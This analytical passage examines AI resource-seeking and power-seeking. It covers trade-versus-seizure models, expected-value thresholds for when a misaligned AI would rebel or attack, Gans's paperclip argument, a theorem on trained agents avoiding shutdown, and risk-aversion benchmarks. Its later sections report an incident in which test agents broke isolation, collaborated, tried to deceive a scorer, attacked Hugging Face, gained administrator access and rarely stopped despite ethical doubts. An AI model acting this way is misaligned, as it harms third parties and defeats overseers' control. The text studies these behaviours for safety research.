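The agent should invest 100 units, the point where one more unit of investment extracts exactly one more unit of resources. Investing more would still extract resources, but fewer than it used, so the agent would have less left for paperclips. These extra investments therefore aren't "cheap lunches" in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense. However, if somebody gave the agent 50 more units, it could make more paperclips.

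If the world holds fewer units of a resource than the agent would choose to extract, the agent should take all of them. Whether it stops early or takes everything therefore depends on how much there is and how quickly returns diminish.

An agent that has the resources to develop a technology may still have reasons not to. Bostrom suggests that a world government might avoid a technology with good uses because it would also make rebellion easier. An agent might also have made a binding commitment not to develop something that would now be convenient.

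A shortage of opportunities can have the same effect as high costs. Bostrom notes that if other agents have already secured all the accessible resources in space, an agent that starts late may have nowhere to expand. It could still trade with the owners or try to take what they have.

### Trade, seizure and restraint

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model predicts that a powerful AI system will trade only while trade brings in more than force would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the system isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. They are responding to J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that such systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade.

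The comparison depends on the agent's goal as well as its strength. Suppose an agent has 10 units of resources. It can leave others alone and keep its 10, trade and end up with 16, or try to seize what others have. Seizure leaves it with 40 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be for seizure to have the highest expected score.

| Agent's score | Needed to beat restraint | Needed to beat trade |
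|---|---|---|
| Equal to its resources | 25% | 40% |
| Square root of its resources | 50% | 63% |
| Equal to its resources, up to a cap of 16 | 63% | Never |

The capped agent can get everything it wants through trade, so seizure can at best equal trade. If nobody will trade, it should attempt a seizure when its chance of success is above 63 per cent. A satiable agent is therefore reluctant to take risks only if it can get what it wants more safely.

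All three agents would benefit from a gift when they have 10 units, but they differ in how much risk they should accept to get more. The table also assumes that the agent makes the choice only once. If it could trade again every year, it would also lose all its future trades if a seizure failed, so seizing would need a higher chance of success to be worthwhile.

### Agents whose demands are cheap to meet

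Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. He argues that whether such a system attacks depends on what it expects from cooperation, compared with what it expects from successful and from failed aggression. If a successful attack is worth S to the system, a failed one is worth F, cooperation is worth C and the chance of success is p, it should attack when

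pS + (1 − p)F > C.

An attack becomes less attractive as its chance of success falls or the gap between S and C narrows. Shulman suggests that if we can't build reliably safe systems, we might reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. We could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops a similar proposal. It describes a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) that thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of giving it control of the universe. If the AI's utility is proportional to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion.

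Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse instead, with a utility for wealth w (in dollars) of roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

More money always raises this utility, but the utility can never reach 1, so a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe is worth at most 0.5 to the agent. With $394, the agent's utility is already 98 per cent of the limit. If the agent thinks people will pay what they promise with probability q, an offer of x dollars is worth q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) to it. The table gives the smallest offer that would make cooperation better than rebellion.

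| Chance that people pay | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|
| 90% | About $81 |
| 60% | About $179 |
| 51% | About $394 |
| 50.1% | About $622 |
| 50% or less | No offer is enough |

Spread out over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. But as the last row shows, offering an AI more won't help if it is more confident of winning than of receiving its payment. Forethought accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs, and hopes to make agreements with weaker ones first.

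An agent can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose it can either cooperate, with a 51 per cent chance of getting $394, or steal, with a 99 per cent chance of getting $10. The agent above should cooperate. If we replace 0.01 with 0.1 in its utility function, $10 gives it 63 per cent of the highest possible utility, and it should steal.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers other desires that an AI might develop by accident, such as wanting high scores from the program that grades its work. Developers could give the AI those high scores unless they caught it misbehaving. The post compares this to feeding people, because hunger isn't a wicked motive but would lead almost anyone to steal if that were the only way to eat.

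Redwood Research proposes finding out how much is enough by looking for a reward that the AI finds about as attractive as a 99 per cent chance of the best thing developers could cheaply provide. If the AI is also 90 per cent sure that the developers will keep their word, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above about 89 per cent (0.99 × 0.9).

This calculation assumes that all the AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy. If the AI also has an ambitious goal, satisfying its other wants might leave it free to concentrate on that goal. The post makes the same point about political regimes, since well-fed opponents have more time and energy to organise a rebellion.

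### How risk-averse current models are

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measures how much of a gamble's average payoff language models would give up to get a guaranteed payment instead. The last row of the table below gives the corresponding figures for an agent with Forethought's utility function, calculated for a gamble with equal chances of paying twice the average payoff or nothing.

| | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
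|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Forethought's agent | 5% | Over 99.9% |

Opus 5 and Gemini resemble Forethought's agent at $10, but not at $10 million. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), an experiment at a single scale therefore cannot characterise these models' attitudes to risk. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, were close to risk-neutral at every scale.

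Developers may be able to train a stronger aversion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions of an agent with Forethought's utility function, including statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then trained four open models to answer as if they always had the description in front of them. (One of the co-authors, Elliott Thornley, also co-wrote Forethought's proposal.)

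The researchers tested the models on choices between gambles and compared them with models trained directly on such choices. The two kinds of training gave similar results on the standard questions. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely", the two Qwen models with character training chose the right option in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, while Qwen models trained directly on gambles did so in 46 to 57 per cent. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better.

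The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards. These tests used hypothetical choices, so they provide only indirect evidence of what a model would do with a real chance to seize resources.

### Why a paperclip maker might hold back

The comparison of trade and seizure took the chance of success as given. Gans asks what an agent would have to do to become strong enough to seize resources. He starts from an economic model called the jungle, in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. Each person has a strength s from 0 to 1 and holds f(s) units of resources. The AI starts with no power, but it can reach strength s by spending c(s) and then take the resources of everyone weaker.

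According to Gans's Proposition 2, the AI will take everything if f(s) is greater than the slope of c(s) at every level of strength, so that each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, so that f(s) = 1. If c(s) = s², the AI should stop at a strength of 0.5, where it has taken half of all resources and used a quarter of the total to gain strength. If c(s) = 0.4s², gaining strength takes few enough resources that the AI should take everything.

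Gans then assumes instead that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining more power requires an AI specialised in accumulating power. The paperclip maker would have the same difficulty controlling this new AI as people have controlling the paperclip maker. The new AI would be stronger and would take the same resources for a different purpose, leaving the paperclip maker with no paperclips. Gans therefore concludes in Proposition 3 that the paperclip maker will never switch it on.

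The paperclip maker could still switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paperclips, because in the model a research AI gains no power to take resources. The paperclip maker would get everything else it needed through voluntary trade.

The conclusion depends on the new AI being certain to take the resources for itself. Suppose the paperclip maker can make 100 paperclips alone or 1,000 with a loyal helper, and a disloyal helper would leave it with none. It should switch the helper on if the chance of loyalty is above 10 per cent. Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could give the helper the goal of handing over whatever it gathers, but he thinks the helper might still keep accumulating power in case it needed more later.

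Gans also admits that the result disappears if an AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal. This seems the more serious difficulty. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible could buy faster processors, or switch on a copy of itself, and it would have little reason to fear a copy with the same goal. The LessWrong wiki suggests that if two AIs have the same goals, the weaker might destroy itself so that the stronger can control the universe.

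Gans does not claim that his argument makes powerful AI safe. *AI and the paperclip problem*, his VoxEU column explaining the argument to a wider audience, concludes that the greater risk is a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

### Options that other agents can see

Gans's paperclip maker holds back because it couldn't control a new helper. An agent can also be worse off for having an option it fully controls, if other agents know it has that option. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such situations in bargaining and war, and argued that giving up options can strengthen a negotiator's position.

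In a small game, a supplier decides whether to deliver wire to a paperclip maker before receiving payment. If the maker pays, it gains 3 and the supplier gains 2. If the maker acquires a fast truck, it can instead drive off with the wire without paying, in which case it gains 5 and the supplier loses 2. If the supplier refuses to deliver, both get 0.

| The maker's situation | What the supplier does | Maker's gain | Supplier's gain |
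|---|---|---|---|
| No truck | Delivers | 3 | 2 |
| A truck that the supplier knows about | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| A truck that the supplier doesn't know about | Delivers | 5 | −2 |

The supplier knows that a maker with a truck would do better by driving off, so it refuses to deliver. The truck therefore leaves the maker 3 points worse off, even if it was a gift. Leaving it in the garage doesn't help, because the supplier can't be sure that it will stay there. The maker would do better to destroy the truck in front of the supplier, and should be willing to give up almost 3 points to do so.

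This doesn't contradict the proof that a larger feasible set can't lower an agent's best score, because that proof requires the old plans to keep their values. In the game, the maker can still plan to pay for the wire, but that plan is no longer worth 3 because the supplier won't deliver any.

The truck does no harm if the supplier trusts the maker enough. If the supplier thinks the maker will drive off with probability t, its expected payoff from delivering is 2(1 − t) − 2t, which is positive when t is below a half. Bostrom suggests that an agent might earn such trust by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting others verify this. The maker could then keep the truck for deliveries and still get its wire.

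## Whether agents seek the resources that would help them

An agent may not pursue a resource that would help it, even when acquiring the resource would be worth the effort. It may not notice the opportunity, may not plan far enough ahead to see the benefit, or may have another aim that the acquisition would damage.

### Goals and agents

Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, a claim about what would help to achieve many goals, from Goal Pursuit, a claim about what agents will do. Agents usually have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice some for another, as in his example of the bank.

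For example, suppose an office assistant program scores 1 point for each report it finishes and loses points for breaking its owner's rules. By taking over another department's computers without permission, it could finish 20 more reports. To maximise its score, it should take the computers if breaking the rule subtracts 5 points and leave them alone if it subtracts 50. The computers are equally useful for writing reports in both cases, and the assistant would gain 20 points either way if the department lent them.

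A defender of Omohundro could correctly reply that the assistant has a single reward function with two terms, which it maximises by leaving the computers alone. For a perfect maximiser, Thorstad's point then becomes one about the drawbacks of acquiring resources, including damage to the agent's other aims. But the reply doesn't address another difficulty that Thorstad mentions. Many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, roughly as expected-utility maximisers do, and it isn't obvious that they will.

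Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how much an agent will seek. Thorstad looks forward to his monthly salary, which is a form of resource-seeking, but few people would seize total control of humanity even if they could. He therefore distinguishes a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues mainly against this claim.

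Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. This allows for agents like Thorstad, whose respect for the law counteracts his interest in money. Omohundro thinks an agent will seek resources unless its designers have given it a reason not to. But Thorstad thinks a system trained on vast amounts of human writing is likely to understand such reasons already, and that anyone who expects it to ignore them needs an argument.

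### What seeking a resource requires

An agent can deliberately seek a resource only if it can represent the opportunity to get it. An ordinary chess program cannot represent the option of buying a computer. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a suggestion by the researcher Eric Drexler that even superintelligence might consist of many narrow services, each built for a particular task, instead of one general agent. A service that only translates documents could benefit from a faster processor without being able to seek one.

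The agent must also plan far enough ahead. If the chess robot plans only two years ahead, it will not give up wins now to earn a computer, even if it has ten years left to play and would win many more games overall by doing so.

Finally, the agent must have no contrary aim strong enough to stop it. The office assistant has such an aim when it loses 50 points for breaking the rule, but not when it loses 5.

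None of this is necessary if training rewarded the acquisition itself. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained where trees were plentiful and learned to chop them down as fast as possible. When researchers moved it to new environments, it deforested them. Like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests, it needed no plan for using what it gathered. We can only tell whether an agent seeks a resource as a means to something else by seeing what it does when the resource is plainly useless.

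### A theorem about trained agents

Turner and colleagues count reward functions in their theorems, which cover optimal policies. They left it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take a step in that direction in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They apply a theorem that Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, but count only goals that fit what the agent did in training.

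They call these goals the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always had a coin at the far end. Running to the end is the best policy whether the agent wants the coin or only wants to reach the end, so both goals are in the set. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

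Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. It can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly.

Suppose the agent does best to shut down under one of the goals in the set. We can make another goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit. The agent encountered neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well as the old one. But under the new goal, the agent does better to keep running, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly.

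Suppose the agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. Shutting down gives it 12 points once, while another state gives it 1 point for every step it stays there. Staying is worth 10 points in total, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 point and staying is worth 120, so the agent stays.

If there are n suitable states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of goals favour carrying on, leaving ties aside, for the same reason as at the fork with k end states. A state is suitable only if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than one. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can then stay, its discounted visits add up to about 3.9 with a discount rate of 0.9, but only about 0.004 with a rate of 0.5. An impatient agent may therefore have few or no suitable states.

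### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and hope that later work will relax them:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

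The rule against negative rewards matters because an agent that loses a point at every step does best to shut down as soon as it can. The last assumption matters because training limits which rewards the agent can attach to familiar states, so we couldn't swap those rewards freely. The shutdown state must also be new to the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has practised shutting down.

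The hardest assumption to accept is that training picks a goal at random, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Many reward functions agree about the training levels but disagree about levels with the coin elsewhere. If training had picked one of them at random, the agent could have done almost anything in the new levels, but it behaved as it had in training. Training seems to favour goals that extend familiar behaviour in a simple way, and for some systems that could mean continuing to follow instructions.

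The theorem is also about shutdown, not resources. An agent that avoids shutdown might stay in a harmless state it likes and gather nothing. To prove a similar result about resources, we would have to show that goals that favour leaving a resource alone are outnumbered by their counterparts that favour taking it. Whether this is true depends on what the resource makes possible and what the agent must give up to get it.

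*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another way training could produce power-seeking agents. Suppose a system has already developed a broad goal that its developers didn't intend. If it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training and earn high rewards, which will reinforce the unintended goal. This argument doesn't depend on goals being chosen at random, but it does depend on the system already having such a goal and being able to predict how its supervisors will react.

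### What a model says it would do

Thorstad expects serious errors of this kind to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He tested the idea informally on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's story, a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials.

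Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

The answer shows that the model could recognise a conflict between the goal and other people's welfare and rank the two. It is weak evidence about how the model would act, because Thorstad pointed out the harm in the question and refusing carried no penalty. An agent partway through a long task has to detect the harm without being prompted, and may fail the task if it avoids causing it.

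### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the data couldn't be retrieved using the specified flaw.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation then found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

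Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of the tasks. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

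The agents therefore put a lot of effort into getting information they didn't need. Whether an agent seeks a resource depends on what it believes the resource would do for it, so a mistaken belief can lead it to seek something useless.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, and most gave more than one reason.

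| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The system also picked out each agent's main reason for joining, which was the scorer for about 60 agents, solutions or records for about 30, and something else for about 10. Two thirds of the agents mentioned general-purpose resources, but few seem to have joined mainly to get them.

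### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra thinks the agents did much of this for "instrumental convergence-type reasons". In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, she contrasts them with earlier systems that cheated on tests, typically by finding a file they weren't supposed to see and editing it, with a clear idea of how this would raise their score. The agents in July also put a lot of work into getting better internet access, which they often described as a general capability that might help the group.

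According to the report, agents often had no clear explanation of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. Near the end of the period, some obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, and the investigators don't know whether those agents used it.

An agent that seeks better internet access may not yet know what it will use it for. This makes its behaviour closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted than a search for the scorer's code, which an agent wants for one particular use.

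The evidence is thinner for computing power, the resource that appears most often in the theory. Each agent had a fixed budget and spent much of its planning worrying about how much was left. Cotra believes that if an agent had found an easy way to launch more agents, it would have told the others and they would have used it, but the investigation doesn't test this prediction. She thinks the agents lacked the necessary permissions at the time.

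Some agents also weighed what they stood to lose. One had planned an experiment from which the others would have learned more about the scorer. Shortly before submitting its answer, it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 per cent chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own task, and called it off.

Other agents went ahead with such experiments. Many believed the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little to lose by helping but nothing to gain. Cotra's post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* says that agents were often keen to improve the group's capabilities even when this had no particular benefit for their own tasks. So at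 least some of them seem to have had more than one goal, as Thorstad would expect, but the second goal led them to acquire more resources rather than fewer.

### Contrary aims that did not hold

Thorstad's argument depends on agents having other concerns that hold them back. When investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts from the agents in July, they found that the agents often acknowledged doing something outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but very rarely stopped because of it.

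*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. We can't infer that 90 per cent of all the agents were willing to attack a company, because most of those on the board had impossible tasks and had found the board while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, for example, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them and the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent. The other agents may never have had the same opportunity, so we can't count them as having refused it.

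The incident shows that an agent able to recognise a wrong may still commit it. That is a reason not to read much into GPT-4o's refusal, although the agents were different models under very different conditions. The incident doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because these agents were trying to pass a test and, according to Cotra, hardly thought about humans.

### Other explanations

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they had no time to check in detail how it sorted the reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. Even an accurate summary of an agent's written reasoning might not show what caused its behaviour. Several other explanations also fit at least part of the evidence.

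One explanation is that the agents simply wanted a high score. This accounts very well for their interest in the scorer. It is also consistent with instrumental convergence, because agents can seek resources in order to raise a test score. But these agents all had much the same goal, which limits what we can conclude about agents with other goals.

Another explanation is that training had rewarded the behaviour. Cotra says that, according to OpenAI's report, agents had set up message boards in the same way during training, and that training appears to have reinforced this. It had also reinforced some attempts to break out of test environments. This could explain why agents joined the board so readily, but not the whole plan, since no agent had attacked Hugging Face during training.

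According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also trains its models to work in groups under the direction of other agents, because large groups are useful to customers, and this habit may carry over to cooperation that nobody has authorised. That would help explain why agents accepted assignments and risked their own tasks for others.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training could give an agent several kinds of goal at once: to succeed at the present task, to do the sorts of things that led to success before, and to gain generally useful capabilities. An agent with the last of these goals would collect resources even when it had no use for them, like the agent that collected keys.

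One episode suggests that the agents sought at least some resources as a means to an end. A leading agent sent others to look for a possible connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. They found none, and it seemed to give up on the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

Imitation of human writing probably explains some of the language. Cotra notes that models learn concepts such as sacrifice and the collective from human text. Many characters in human stories also gather money, weapons and allies. But imitation alone poorly explains days of technical work directed at one scorer.

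The task itself may also have prompted the behaviour. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that an instruction to break into a program puts a model in a hacker's frame of mind. Cotra thinks it mattered more that the tasks were impossible. She mentions a biology task that OpenAI describes, in which an agent that lacked a tool it needed also broke out of its test environment and cheated. This case shows that the behaviour can occur without a hacking task, but it doesn't show how much difference a hacking task makes.

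The agents may also have followed one another. About 20 per cent of those on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them announced that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90 per cent. Agents that weigh benefits against drawbacks would respond this way to a better opportunity, but so would agents that copy the rest of the group.

Counting more incidents would not distinguish between these explanations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by getting round safeguards or by acquiring or using resources it wasn't meant to. The rating does not record why the agent did so.

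Experiments could do better by changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Resources are a means to a high score | Convince agents that more resources can't raise the score | They stop gathering |
| Training rewarded the gathering itself | The same change | They carry on gathering |
| Hacking tasks prompt the behaviour | Use impossible tasks from another field | They gather much less |
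| Agents copy one another | Offer the same opportunity to agents working alone | Fewer of them take it |

More than one explanation could be right, in which case each change would reduce the gathering without ending it. The investigators could not run such tests on the main model in the attack because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.
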